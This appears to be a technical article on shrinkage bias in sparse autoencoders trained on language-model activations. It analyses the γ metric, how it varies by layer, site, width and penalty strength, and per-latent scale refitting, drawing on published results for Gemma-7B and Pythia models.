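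Shah's answer is right for R/C, because γ = 1 when a reconstruction is shorter than its input by exactly the amount that minimizes error at its angle. Marks's doubt is justified for RC, which equals γC² and is therefore below 1 for every imperfect SAE with a well-chosen scale. The figure is no longer puzzling either, because it shows the square-root formula, which equals 1 whenever R/C does. Shah's claim that γ captures only the bias from the penalty is slightly too strong, because undertraining or unfamiliar data can also change γ.

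### Errors that cancel between latents

One multiplier for the whole SAE can't describe thousands of latents that err by different amounts. Take two latents with orthogonal unit-length decoder directions d₁ and d₂ and no offset, and let

x = 5d₁ + 3d₂ and x̂ = 4d₁ + 4d₂

The first activation is 20% too low and the second is 33% too high. The squared norm of x̂ is 16 + 16 = 32, and its inner product with x is 20 + 12 = 32, so γ = 1. The squared norm of x is 34 and the squared error is 2, so the formula for logged quantities also gives γ = 64/(32 + 34 − 2) = 1.

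Many other reconstructions also give γ = 1. For a single input, γ = 1 means that x̂ is perpendicular to x − x̂. The points with this property form a sphere whose diameter is the line segment from the origin to x, and x is only one of those points. The two latents also don't have to fire together. If the first fires on half of the inputs and the second on the other half, with the same true and reported activations, A and B are both 16 and γ is still 1.

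This can't happen in a fully trained L1 SAE with orthogonal latents, because the scaling argument applies to each latent separately and every latent's activations are too low on average. But it can happen when latents overlap. In the earlier example, where latent A overlaps with B and C, suppose each true activation is 5. The penalty raises A to 5.37 and lowers B and C to 4.27. For this input γ is 0.94, which correctly indicates that the reconstruction is too short. But dividing all three activations by γ raises A to 5.68, nearly twice as far from its true value as before.

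Even when the activations of all latents are biased in the same direction, γ mostly reflects the strong ones. For orthogonal latents without an offset, 1/γ is the average of the corrections that the individual latents need, weighted by their squared activations. For an input with two latents of true strengths 20 and 1, the deficit predicted for Wright and Sharkey's settings gives γ = 0.97, although the weaker latent loses 51% of its activation. A researcher checking for a faint concept could not detect this loss from γ.

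### Inputs with large norms

Across inputs, 1/γ is likewise an average of the best multiplier for each input, weighted by the squared norm of its reconstruction. Suppose 999 inputs out of 1,000 have norm 1 and an SAE reconstructs them in the right direction at norm 0.8. The remaining input has norm 100, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. Then

γ = (999 × 0.64 + 10,000) / (999 × 0.8 + 10,000) = 0.985

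So 99.9% of the reconstructions are 20% too short, but γ indicates a bias of only 1.5%. The mean of the per-input norm ratios would be 0.80.

Because the weights depend on the reconstruction's norm, inputs that an SAE inflates count for more than inputs that it shrinks. If all inputs have the same norm and the SAE reconstructs most of them at 0.8 of their length, γ still reaches 1 if it reconstructs the other 7.4% at twice their length. Naihin and Stambler found that their BatchTopK SAE reconstructed the longest inputs at far more than double their length.

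The choice of tokens therefore matters, because the special token that marks the beginning of a text often has an activation with an extreme norm. *SAEBench* excludes this token, the end-of-text token and padding from all its evaluations, because some SAEs weren't trained on them, including those in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Delisle and Tan report excluding only padding. Values of γ measured under different conventions are comparable only if the activations of the tokens they treat differently have ordinary norms.

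Differences in scale between layers do not affect γ. *Gemma Scope* describes raw activation norms that vary by orders of magnitude across layers and sites, and its SAEs train on activations divided by a fixed number for each site. This division changes A and B by the same factor, so γ stays the same and is easier to compare across layers than the penalty strength λ. However, rescaling each activation vector to the same length can change γ, because it changes how much each input counts.

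### The decoder's offset

Dividing x̂ by γ rescales the offset b_dec along with the latents' contribution, so the offset masks shrinkage in γ as it does in the norm ratio. In the earlier example, where the offset has length 10 and the latents' contribution is 20% too short, γ is 116/120 ≈ 0.97, close to the norm ratio of 0.96.

Data with a large mean make the problem much worse. A trained offset supplies whatever part of the mean the latents do not, so the average reconstruction equals the average input even if the latents are far too weak. In the synthetic data described earlier, the mean input accounted for about 98.8% of the average squared norm. If an SAE for those data reproduced the mean exactly but only half of each input's deviation from it, A would be 0.988 + 0.003 and B 0.988 + 0.006, as fractions of the mean squared input norm, and γ would be 0.997.

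In the extreme case, no latent fires and the SAE always outputs b_dec. If b_dec is the mean input, A and B are equal and γ is exactly 1. Two of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs came close to this. Both were trained on the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, and they had an L0 of 0.0 and γ values of 1.009 and 1.007. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applies the metric to SAEs for models that play chess and Othello, reports unstable values when L0 is near zero, possibly because the offset in those SAEs contributes little, which would make γ a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

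Subtracting b_dec from both x̂ and x before computing γ fixes this, as it does for the norm ratio. γ is then the best divisor for the latents' contribution alone. In the example with an offset of length 10, it is 16/20 = 0.8, which matches the latents' true deficit. For an SAE whose latents never fire, it is 0/0, which is undefined, so the SAE no longer appears unbiased.

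## How the bias varies with layer, site, dictionary width and penalty strength

Most of the published values of γ come from one set of training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list γ for 142 L1-trained SAEs, 88 on Gemma-7B and 54 on Pythia-2.8B, and for 142 Gated SAEs. They also give each SAE's penalty coefficient, L0, dictionary width, loss recovered and share of latents that still fire. The SAEs cover three kinds of site: the residual stream, the output of an MLP block, and the output of an attention layer before its final linear map.

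Among the L1-trained SAEs, γ ranges from 0.554 to 2.179, but the extremes come from runs in which most latents had died. At least half of the latents are live in 47 of the Gemma-7B SAEs, and γ is between 0.715 and 0.911 for all but one of these. For the 42 such SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, γ is between 0.747 and 0.986. So an L1-trained SAE with at least half of its latents live typically produces reconstructions that are 1% to 29% too short.

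### Penalty strength

The table gives γ for SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with L0 in brackets. An asterisk marks SAEs in which fewer than half the latents are live. Where several runs share a coefficient, the table shows only one run.

| Coefficient (× 10⁻⁵) | Attention | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | – | – | 0.773 (10) |
| 9 | 0.715 (11) | – | 0.810 (16) |
| 7 | 0.755 (16) | 0.852 (16) | 0.824 (21) |
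| 5 | 0.786 (25) | 0.865 (26) | 0.879 (28) |
| 4 | 0.802 (33) | 0.889 (38) | 0.874 (46) |
| 3 | 0.841 (50) | 0.894 (57) | 1.019* (39) |
| 2 | 0.878 (97) | 0.899 (76) | 0.983* (49) |
| 1.5 | 0.867 (149) | 0.965* (105) | 2.179* (50) |
| 1 | 0.895 (330) | 0.911 (321) | 0.997* (125) |

A weaker penalty reduces shrinkage at all three sites. In the attention column, γ rises from 0.715 to 0.895 as the coefficient falls. In the residual stream, it rises from 0.773 to 0.874 before the latents start to die. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same trend on the neuron activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. In their results, γ for the L1-trained SAEs was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew and L0 dropped.

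The improvement is much smaller than the change in the penalty. Between the top and bottom of the attention column the coefficient falls ninefold, while the shortfall 1 − γ only goes from 0.285 to 0.105. The formula for a fully trained L1 SAE explains why:

1/γ − 1 = λ·E‖f‖₁ / (2·E‖x̂‖²)

The left side falls from 0.40 to 0.12, a factor of 3.4. For the right side to match, the ratio of the summed activations to the squared norm of the reconstruction must have grown by a factor of about 2.6, which is plausible because L0 grew thirtyfold. A weak penalty shrinks each active latent less, but far more latents are active. An SAE with 330 active latents per input, more than most researchers would want to interpret, still has reconstructions about 10% too short.

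The same runs allow a rough test of the predicted deficit. For the Gemma-7B residual stream, a coefficient of 10 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a one-latent deficit of 15% of the average input norm. At layer 20, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAE with this coefficient has an L0 of 13.8. If that many latents were orthogonal and equally strong, the reconstruction would be too short by 15% × √13.8, or 57%, but the measured γ is 0.797, a shortfall of 20%.

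Overlap between latents can explain some of this difference, but an average cosine of 0.05 would only lower the prediction to about 45%. Two other factors probably matter more. If a few strong latents account for most of the reconstruction, the prediction moves towards the one-latent figure of 15%. The penalty also doesn't apply to the offset b_dec, which may supply a good part of the reconstruction. λ and L0 together predict γ poorly, so it is better to measure γ directly.

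The Gated SAEs are a useful control, because their L1 penalty affects which latents are active but not how large the activations are. Four of the Gemma-7B entries list a negative L0, which is impossible, so they are best ignored. Of the other 84, 73 have γ between 0.98 and 1.02. All 54 on Pythia-2.8B lie between 0.985 and 1.012. On the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 10 has a γ of 0.997, against 0.715 for the L1-trained SAE with an L0 of 11. (Coefficients are not comparable between the two designs, because only the L1-trained SAEs' loss divides the squared error by the average input norm.)

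Difficulty of reconstruction does not explain the low γ of attention outputs. One Gated SAE on the layer 13 attention output recovers only 64% of the loss, yet its γ is 0.992. The Gated values also indicate how precise the measurement is. The design predicts a γ of exactly 1, but all 15 values for Pythia-2.8B's attention outputs from layer 12 onwards are 0.2% to 1.5% lower, so I would not read much into a difference of 0.01 between two SAEs.

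### Attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs

Attention SAEs show the most shrinkage. The next table shows the L1-trained SAE with L0 closest to 20 for each layer and site. Asterisks mean the same as before.

| Model and layer | Attention | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, 4 | 0.827 (18) | 0.954 (20) | 0.966 (16) |
| Pythia-2.8B, 12 | 0.780 (16) | 0.883 (16) | 0.960 (25) |
| Pythia-2.8B, 16 | 0.813 (21) | 0.901 (22) | 0.932* (17) |
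| Pythia-2.8B, 20 | 0.870 (18) | 0.971 (21) | 0.954 (14) |
| Pythia-2.8B, 28 | 0.771 (21) | 0.920 (19) | 0.916* (21) |
| Gemma-7B, 6 | 0.720 (15) | 0.864 (17) | 1.606* (19) |
| Gemma-7B, 13 | 0.721 (23) | 0.882 (23) | 0.838 (18) |
| Gemma-7B, 20 | 0.759 (19) | 0.852 (16) | 0.824 (21) |
| Gemma-7B, 27 | 0.829* (10) | 1.002* (21) | 1.022* (28) |

The attention SAE has the lowest γ in every row. The order of the other two sites depends on the model. On Pythia-2.8B, the MLP and residual-stream SAEs mostly have γ above 0.9, and the residual-stream SAE does at least as well as the MLP SAE in the earlier layers. On Gemma-7B, the residual-stream SAE shrinks activations more than the MLP SAE at the two layers where all three SAEs have mostly live latents.

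Attention SAEs often need a higher coefficient than MLP SAEs to reach an L0 of 20, so their extra shrinkage at matched L0 might only reflect a stronger penalty. Layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B provides a cleaner comparison. The attention and MLP SAEs trained there with a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵ both have 196,608 latents, and their L0 values are close, at 75 and 78. γ is 0.848 for the attention SAE and 0.932 for the MLP SAE, so the attention SAE's shortfall from 1 is more than twice as large.

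By the formula above, the difference must come from the ratio of summed activations to squared reconstruction norm, which is about 2.5 times as large for the attention SAE. Attention outputs may spread their content over many latents of similar strength, while MLP outputs may have a few strong latents or a large constant part that the offset supplies. The published values aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

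The effect of depth is easiest to see in the attention SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained them at all five layers with the same width, learning rate and three coefficients.

| Layer | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.827 | 0.848 | 0.930 |
| 12 | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.848 |
| 16 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.868 |
| 20 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.899 |
| 28 | 0.747 | 0.771 | 0.817 |

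γ differs between layers but shows no steady trend with depth. At every coefficient, it is lowest at layer 28, second lowest at layer 12, and highest at layers 4 and 20. The gap between the highest and lowest layers is 0.10 to 0.12, whereas cutting the coefficient from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raises γ by about 0.07 on average. Gemma-7B's attention SAEs vary less between layers. At a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁵, their γ is 0.777, 0.786 and 0.786 at layers 6, 13 and 20.

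Layers 4 and 20 also have the highest γ among Pythia-2.8B's MLP SAEs, and SAEs at these two layers recover the most loss at both sites. At a coefficient of 6 × 10⁻⁵, the attention SAEs recover 84% and 87% at these layers, against 57% to 72% at the other three. This could be a coincidence, since loss recovered is an unreliable way to compare layers. But a few strong components dominating the activations at these layers would explain the pattern, because they would be easy to reconstruct and would lose only a small fraction to a fixed deficit.

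### Dictionary width

The published runs provide very little evidence about how width affects the bias. Nearly all the L1-trained SAEs have 196,608 latents, and the exceptions, all on Pythia-2.8B, have 49,152. (An appendix to the paper assigns these widths to the Gated SAEs, but the listings for individual runs match the main text, where the L1-trained SAEs are 50% wider to equalise training compute.) Only two sites have SAEs of both widths, and no two SAEs of different widths at the same site share a penalty coefficient.

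The closest pair is on the attention output at layer 16. The narrow SAE with a coefficient of 9 × 10⁻⁵ has a γ of 0.769, and the wide one with a coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵ has 0.798. Judging by how fast γ changes with the coefficient among SAEs of the same width, the weaker penalty accounts for 0.01 to 0.015 of this difference, which leaves perhaps 0.015 to 0.02 for the width. On Gemma-7B, two SAEs that differ only in learning rate can have γ values that far apart.

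The other site, the residual stream at layer 16, is worse for this purpose. The wide SAE with a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵ has only 9.9% of its latents live (about 19,500), while the narrow one with a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵ has 68% live (about 33,600), so the nominally wider dictionary is in effect narrower. The wide SAE's γ is lower, at 0.932 against 0.975, but its penalty is also stronger.

The theory doesn't determine whether a wider dictionary raises or lowers γ. Width enters the formula for γ only through the ratio of summed activations to squared reconstruction norm. A wider dictionary may contain a direction that fits the input closely where a narrower one has to combine several, which would lower the ratio and raise γ. But it may also contain directions for weak components that the narrower one leaves out, which would add small activations with a large relative deficit.

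The SAEs in *SAEBench* are better suited to the question. They include ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. The suite also computes γ, so one could plot γ against L0 for each width and see whether the curves separate. Such a plot should include the share of live latents, given what happened at layer 16.

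### Values above 1

In 22 of the 88 L1-trained SAEs on Gemma-7B, γ is above 1, so the reconstructions are too long on average. Since the penalty only pushes γ below 1, the cause must be incomplete training or mismatched evaluation data.

Nearly all the SAEs with γ above 1 have many dead latents. Of the 41 SAEs with fewer than half of their latents live, 21 have γ above 1, compared with one of the other 47. The largest values of γ are 2.179 at layer 20 of the residual stream (9.5% live), 1.606 at layer 6 (5.1% live) and 1.564 at layer 27 (2.0% live). Rajamanoharan and colleagues periodically reinitialised latents that almost never fired, and report that it was hard to predict which runs would end up with many dead latents.

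Dead latents cannot fully explain values of γ above 1. The highest γ, 2.56, belongs to a Gated SAE on the residual stream at layer 6 with 84.7% of its latents live, and another Gated SAE there has a γ of 1.272 with 91.7% live. The only L1-trained SAE with γ above 1 is an MLP SAE at layer 6 with a coefficient of 10 × 10⁻⁵ and a γ of 1.189. A second SAE with the same site, coefficient and width but a slightly higher learning rate has a γ of 0.794. At least in this case, a small change in training shifted reconstructions from 19% too long to 21% too short.

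The two values above 2 probably reflect a small number of inputs. In terms of γ and the aggregate cosine C, the mean squared error as a fraction of the mean squared input norm is

1 + γ(γ − 2)·C²

An SAE with γ above 2 has a larger squared error than one that always outputs zeros. Yet the SAE with a γ of 2.179 recovers 96.0% of the loss and the one with 2.56 recovers 99.6%, on a scale where outputting zeros scores 0%. The language model's loss weights every token equally, while squared error gives most weight to the inputs with the largest errors. These results could both hold if the SAEs greatly inflate a few inputs with very large norms and reconstruct the rest well. In that case, we can infer almost nothing about a typical reconstruction from their γ.

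SAEs with mostly dead latents make averages of γ misleading. The 11 L1-trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20 have a mean γ of 1.008, which looks like no shrinkage, but the six with mostly live latents have a mean of 0.826. The median of all 11 is closer to this, at 0.879, but still too high because four of the other five SAEs have unusually high values. It seems safer to drop SAEs with mostly dead latents before averaging γ or fitting its trend against the penalty. At this site, the SAEs with the weakest penalties had the most dead latents, so a fit through all the points would exaggerate how much a weaker penalty reduces shrinkage.

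The lowest γ in either model is 0.554, for an attention SAE on Pythia-2.8B with a penalty coefficient of 45 × 10⁻⁵. This looks like shrinkage, but the SAE works too poorly to be useful. It averages only 0.3 active latents per input, and the model does slightly worse with its reconstructions than it does when the activations are replaced with zeros.

### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports γ for two much smaller models: about 0.98 for one trained on transcripts of chess games and about 0.80 for one trained on Othello games. Both models have eight layers and activation vectors with 512 entries, and the SAEs read the residual stream after layer 6.

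The paper does not specify which SAE design these two values describe. It compares standard SAEs with Gated SAEs, and trains each kind both with an ordinary L1 penalty and with "p-annealing", which gradually changes the penalty during training. It presents the values only as a difference between the games in the range of γ. Gated SAEs and p-annealing reduced the bias by similar amounts compared with the standard SAEs, so the 0.80 is most likely the low end of the range, from standard SAEs, but that is a guess from the wording.

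The standard SAEs also have a different loss:

‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f‖₁

The reconstruction error is not squared here, and this changes how shrinkage works. Take a single latent with true strength g, and suppose the input also has a perpendicular part of length e that the dictionary cannot represent. If the activation is too low by δ, the loss is √(δ² + e²) + λ(g − δ). For λ below 1 and a strong enough latent, the minimum is at

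δ = λe / √(1 − λ²)

With the unsquared error, the deficit grows in proportion to e, the size of what the SAE otherwise fails to reconstruct. When λ = 0.1, the deficit is 0.1 for e = 1, 0.5 for e = 5, and zero for e = 0. In the ordinary loss, the deficit is λ/2 whatever the value of e.

This is one possible reason for the gap between the games. If the Othello SAEs leave more of the activation unexplained, they should also shrink more at the same λ. The paper suggests only that the models or the data may differ. These values are not directly comparable with those for Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, since a given λ means something different in each.

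It makes sense that p-annealing reduces shrinkage. The penalty starts as the sum of the activations and ends as the sum of the activations raised to the power 0.2, and the training code adjusts λ each time the exponent changes to keep the total penalty about the same. Cutting every activation by 1% therefore lowers the penalty by 1% at the start of training but by only 0.2% at the end, so the incentive to shrink all the activations together falls to about a fifth of its initial strength.

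### Inputs with large norms

With the ordinary squared-error loss, the constant deficit implies that inputs with larger norms shrink proportionally less when the active latents are the same, even though their larger activations incur a larger penalty. In the earlier example with orthogonal latents of equal strength, an input of norm 20 made up of 25 latents lost 13%. An input of norm 40 made up of the same latents would lose 6%. With 100 such latents, it would lose 13%.

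So the expectation holds only if the number of active latents grows faster than the square of the norm. It is more plausible for the board-game SAEs, which use an unsquared loss. With that loss, if the unexplained part of an input grows in proportion to its norm, the deficit does too, and long and short inputs lose the same fraction.

A trained encoder may not follow either rule. It can shrink activations by subtracting a constant, as the one-latent optimum requires, or by having weights that are too small, which reduces every activation by the same percentage regardless of the input's norm. The values of γ by layer and site cannot distinguish these two causes, because each value pools all the inputs at a site. Computing γ separately for groups of inputs with similar norms would distinguish them.

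The question matters most for massive activations, because γ weights inputs by the squared norm of their reconstructions. Delisle and Tan find that a single direction accounts for 93% to 96% of the variance in the middle layers of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. An L1-trained SAE should reconstruct this component at nearly the right length. They prove that the L1 penalty for representing an input exactly is smallest when every active decoder direction points along the input. A single aligned latent would then carry the component, and because its activation is very large, a fixed deficit would be a tiny fraction of it.

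If so, γ could be close to 1 even though the other latents shrink badly. Suppose 95.5% of the mean squared input norm lies in a component that the SAE reconstructs exactly, and the rest comes out 20% too short. Then

γ = (0.955 + 0.045 × 0.64) / (0.955 + 0.045 × 0.8) = 0.993

This might help explain why residual-stream SAEs on Pythia-2.8B have such high values of γ while the attention SAEs do not. The explanation is an inference, because Delisle and Tan did not study Pythia-2.8B or Gemma-7B, and a share of variance is not quite the same as a share of squared norm.

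There is a limit to how much of the pattern it can explain. If a component with a share w of the mean squared input norm comes out exactly right, then whatever happens to the rest,

γ ≥ 2√w / (1 + √w)

For w = 0.955 the bound is 0.988, but on Pythia-2.8B's residual stream, 16 of the 18 L1-trained SAEs have values below this, mostly between 0.93 and 0.98. Either the dominant component is a smaller part of the activations in Pythia-2.8B than in the other Pythia models, or the SAEs shrink it too. On Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20, the γ of 0.797 implies that at most 44% of the mean squared norm can lie in a perfectly reconstructed component, so massive activations cannot be masking most of the shrinkage in that SAE.

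The dominant direction in the activations could distort comparisons of γ between layers, because its share of the variance changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, that share is 10% after the first layer, about 93% from the fourth to the sixth, and 45% after the second-to-last. In Pythia-1.4B, it falls from 93% in the middle of the network to 11% at the final layer. Even if every layer's SAE underestimated ordinary latents by the same percentage, γ would probably be closer to 1 in the middle layers than at either end. Projecting the dominant direction out of both x and x̂ before computing γ would remove this effect, much as subtracting b_dec removes the effect of the offset.

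## Refitting one scale factor per latent

The relative reconstruction bias γ gives one correction for a whole SAE, so it can equal 1 while one latent is too weak and another too strong. Wright and Sharkey's scale refit gives every latent its own correction. They insert a multiplier s_i between the encoder and the decoder, so that the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i s_i f_i(x) d_i

They then freeze the rest of the SAE, drop the L1 penalty and train the multipliers on squared error alone. If every s_i equals 1, the SAE is unchanged. A multiplier of 1.25 means that the latent's activations were 20% too low for the best reconstruction. Multiplying an activation of zero still gives zero, so the refit cannot activate a latent on an input where it was inactive.

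### Solving for the multipliers

Squared error is a quadratic function of the multipliers, so the best ones solve a set of linear equations. Let x stand for the input minus b_dec. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to each s_j to zero gives

Σ_i s_i E[f_i f_j](d_i·d_j) = E[f_j d_j·x]  for every latent j

The right side measures how far the inputs extend along d_j when latent j is active. The left side is the rescaled latents' total contribution along that direction, including that of other latents that overlap with j and fire on the same inputs. If all the multipliers had to be equal, the best common value would be 1/γ, with γ computed after subtracting b_dec. On the data used for fitting, separate multipliers therefore reduce the squared error at least as much as dividing by γ does.

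Wright and Sharkey trained the multipliers by gradient descent. For their 2,048 latents, though, the matrix of coefficients has only 4.2 million entries, so a computer can solve the system of equations directly. For an SAE with 196,608 latents, the matrix has 39 billion entries, and gradient descent is more practical. A latent that never fires has a row of zeros in the matrix, so its multiplier can take any value.

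Fitting each multiplier on its own takes even less compute, but it gives different answers. In the earlier example, latent A overlaps with both B and C. All three have a true strength of 5, but the penalty leaves A at 5.37 and B and C at 4.27.

| Method | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All three fitted jointly | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| Each fitted alone, the others left at their penalised values | 1.10 | 1.12 |
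| Each fitted alone, the others ignored | 2.05 | 1.87 |

Only the joint fit returns all three activations to 5. The second method leaves B and C too low while fitting A, so it compensates by raising A, which was already too high. The third method attributes to A everything that lies along A's direction, including the parts that B and C supply. All three methods agree if the latents are orthogonal, or if their directions overlap but they never fire on the same input, because the cross terms E[f_i f_j](d_i·d_j) are then zero.

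For a fully trained L1 SAE, the second method requires no fitting. Multiplying one latent's encoder weights and bias by 1 + ε must leave the training loss unchanged to first order, by the same argument that gave the formula for γ. This leads to

s_j = 1 + (λ/2)·E[f_j] / E[f_j²]

The multiplier is always above 1 and is larger for weaker latents. It does not depend on how often the latent fires, since halving the frequency halves both averages. The formula holds even when latents overlap and the encoder is noisy, so it extends the one-latent prediction about frequency to real SAEs. The formula does not apply to jointly fitted multipliers, which can fall below 1, as A's does.

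### Why one multiplier cannot undo a constant deficit

The one-latent theory predicts that strong and weak activations lose the same absolute amount, λ/2. A multiplier adds more to strong activations than to weak ones. Suppose a latent has true strengths of 1 on one input and 5 on another, and reads 0.5 and 4.5. The best multiplier is

(0.5 × 1 + 4.5 × 5) / (0.5² + 4.5²) = 23/20.5 = 1.12

which changes the readings to 0.56 and 5.05. The squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.195, a reduction of 61%. Adding 0.5 to both readings would remove all of it. The multiplier follows the strong activation, because that one dominates the squared error, and leaves the weak one 44% too low.

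If a latent is orthogonal to the others and has a constant deficit, the best multiplier removes a fraction E[f]²/E[f²] of its squared error, with averages taken over the inputs on which it fires. The fraction is 100% if the latent always fires at the same strength and 50% if its activations follow an exponential distribution. The multiplier doesn't reduce the error on inputs where the true strength was below λ/2, because the latent is inactive there.

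When latents overlap, a latent's deficit also depends on which other latents are active. If the encoder found the best penalised activations, latent A in the example would have an activation of 4.49 when it fires alone and 5.37 when it fires with B and C. It would need a multiplier of 1.11 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, so a single scale factor fitted to both would fall between these values and correct neither case exactly.

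A learned shift would correct a constant deficit better than a scale factor, but adding it to the encoder bias would also change when latents activate. For a lone latent, the bias of −λ/2 both lowers its activations and keeps it inactive on weak inputs, so raising the bias to zero restores the missing amount but removes the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by fitting both a multiplier and a shift while using the original encoder to determine which latents are active.

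The multipliers also measure how far activations are from the values that reconstruct the input best, which can differ from the latents' true strengths. Suppose a latent's true strength is 5, and whenever it fires the input also contains a component of length 3 that is missing from the dictionary and has a cosine of 0.4 with the latent's direction. The activation that reconstructs the input best is then 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.2. Statisticians call the extra 1.2 omitted-variable bias. A penalty with λ/2 = 0.5 lowers the activation to 5.7, which is still above the true strength. The refit correctly reverses the penalty's effect by raising the activation back to 6.2, but this moves it further from the true strength.

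### Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning experiment

Wright and Sharkey started from their six Pythia-70m SAEs and fine-tuned each one in several ways without the L1 penalty. Every variant trained the multipliers, and most also trained some of the SAE's other parameters. A control kept the original design and the penalty. All the runs, including the control, trained on the same additional 100 million tokens of OpenWebText.

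The table gives the average reductions over the six layers. The perplexity gap is the increase in the language model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy loss) when the reconstructions are spliced in.

| Variant | Trained parameters | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | All of the original SAE, with penalty | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale | s | 6.0% | 15.6% |
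| Unrotated decoder | s, b_dec | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Decoder | s, W_dec, b_dec | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Unrotated encoder | s, b_enc | Rejected | Rejected |
| Encoder | s, W_enc, b_enc | Rejected | Rejected |
| Unrotated all | s, b_enc, b_dec | Rejected | Rejected |

The control barely improved, so the gains of the other variants did not come from extra training alone. This small improvement also indicates that the original SAEs were close to a minimum of their penalised loss, at least on average. Wright and Sharkey report that most variants converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, much faster than the original training.

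Rajamanoharan and colleagues rejected the three variants that trained any part of the encoder because many more latents became active, even when the encoder bias was the only encoder parameter trained. Without the penalty, training lets a latent fire weakly whenever that lowers the squared error a little, so the bias rises and the threshold falls. The resulting SAE may reconstruct its inputs better, but its code is no longer sparse. They see this as a basic limit of fine-tuning as a remedy, because it cannot free all of an SAE's parameters from the penalty's influence without losing sparsity or making the directions harder to interpret.

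With the encoder frozen, training only the 2,048 multipliers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training them together with the whole decoder, which has about a million weights. Training b_dec as well added almost nothing. The multipliers don't change any latent's direction or which latents are active, so Wright and Sharkey expect them not to affect how interpretable the latents are. Retraining the decoder does change the directions, but only slightly. The average cosine between a latent's old and new directions was 0.983, an angle of about 11 degrees.

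The norm ratios below come from the variant that trained the whole decoder.

| Layer | Norm ratio before | Norm ratio after | Increase in norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 1% |

These figures help show how much of the shortfall in the first five layers came from scale, which the original norm ratios did not show. Reconstructions in those layers grew by 7% to 10% once the penalty was removed. That growth slightly overstates the correction in scale, because better decoder directions also allow longer reconstructions.

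The ratios in layers 1 to 5 are still 2% to 8% below 1. This gap is not necessarily leftover shrinkage, because imperfect reconstructions should be shorter than their inputs and, without the penalty, γ is 1 on the training data at convergence.

In layer 6 the norm ratio hardly changed, but the squared error fell by 12%. Some latents there may have been too strong and others too weak, so that their errors cancelled in the overall norm. The new decoder directions may also explain part of the drop in error.

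### Strength, frequency and the size of the correction

If the theory is right, weak latents should need larger multipliers than strong ones, and how often a latent fires should make no difference. Wright and Sharkey tested this at layer 5, again with the variant that trained the whole decoder, and report similar results at the other layers. They compared each latent's multiplier with the logarithms of its average activation when active and its firing frequency. They left out a group of very rare latents that were effectively dead and that fine-tuning had barely changed.

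They ran the same comparison on each latent's average increase in activation, in absolute units. If the deficit were constant, the increase should be about the same for every latent and so uncorrelated with strength.

| Quantity | Correlation with log strength | Correlation with log frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | −0.71 | 0.79 |
| Multiplier, other variable held fixed | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| Increase in activation | −0.08 | 0.57 |
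| Increase in activation, other variable held fixed | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The multipliers fit the prediction about strength fairly well. Weak latents needed larger multipliers, even among latents of similar frequency. Controlling for frequency weakens the correlation between strength and multiplier from −0.71 to −0.50, because strength and frequency are related. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.58 between them, so latents that fired often tended to fire weakly.

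Wright and Sharkey read the additive test's correlation of −0.08 between a latent's strength and its absolute increase as mostly agreeing with the theory. But at a given frequency, stronger latents received larger absolute increases, with a correlation of 0.38. The overall correlation is near zero because strong latents tended to be rare, and rare latents received smaller increases. The deficit at layer 5 therefore seems to lie somewhere between a constant amount and a constant percentage.

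Part of this could still be consistent with a constant deficit. By the formula for a fully trained SAE, a multiplier raises a latent's activation by an average of (λ/2)·E[f]²/E[f²], again averaging over the inputs on which the latent fires. This increase equals λ/2 only if the latent always fires at the same strength, and is λ/4 if its activations are exponentially distributed. If stronger latents had steadier activations, they would get larger increases even if every activation had lost the same amount. Wright and Sharkey don't report how much each latent's activations vary.

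The correlation with frequency is harder to explain, because the theory predicts none. It was at least as large as the correlation with strength in every version of the test. Overlap is one possible cause, because jointly fitted multipliers depend on which latents fire together. Another is retraining the decoder, since weak and frequent latents rotated the most and a latent whose direction improves can support a larger activation. At the average cosine of 0.983, however, this would add less than 2% to the activation.

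The correlation might also be partly an artefact of training. A rare latent's multiplier gets few updates, so if the multipliers started at 1, those of rare latents may have stayed too close to 1. That would make frequent latents appear to need larger corrections. Wright and Sharkey advise training beyond apparent convergence when studying extremely rare latents. Solving the linear equations exactly, with the decoder frozen, would rule out both this explanation and the one based on rotation.

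### Regression dilution

Activations can also be too low even without a sparsity penalty. In linear regression, random error in the predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero, an effect called regression dilution. Error in the outcome makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. An SAE's encoder is a noisy predictor because each latent's encoder weights also pick up features whose directions overlap with the latent's own.

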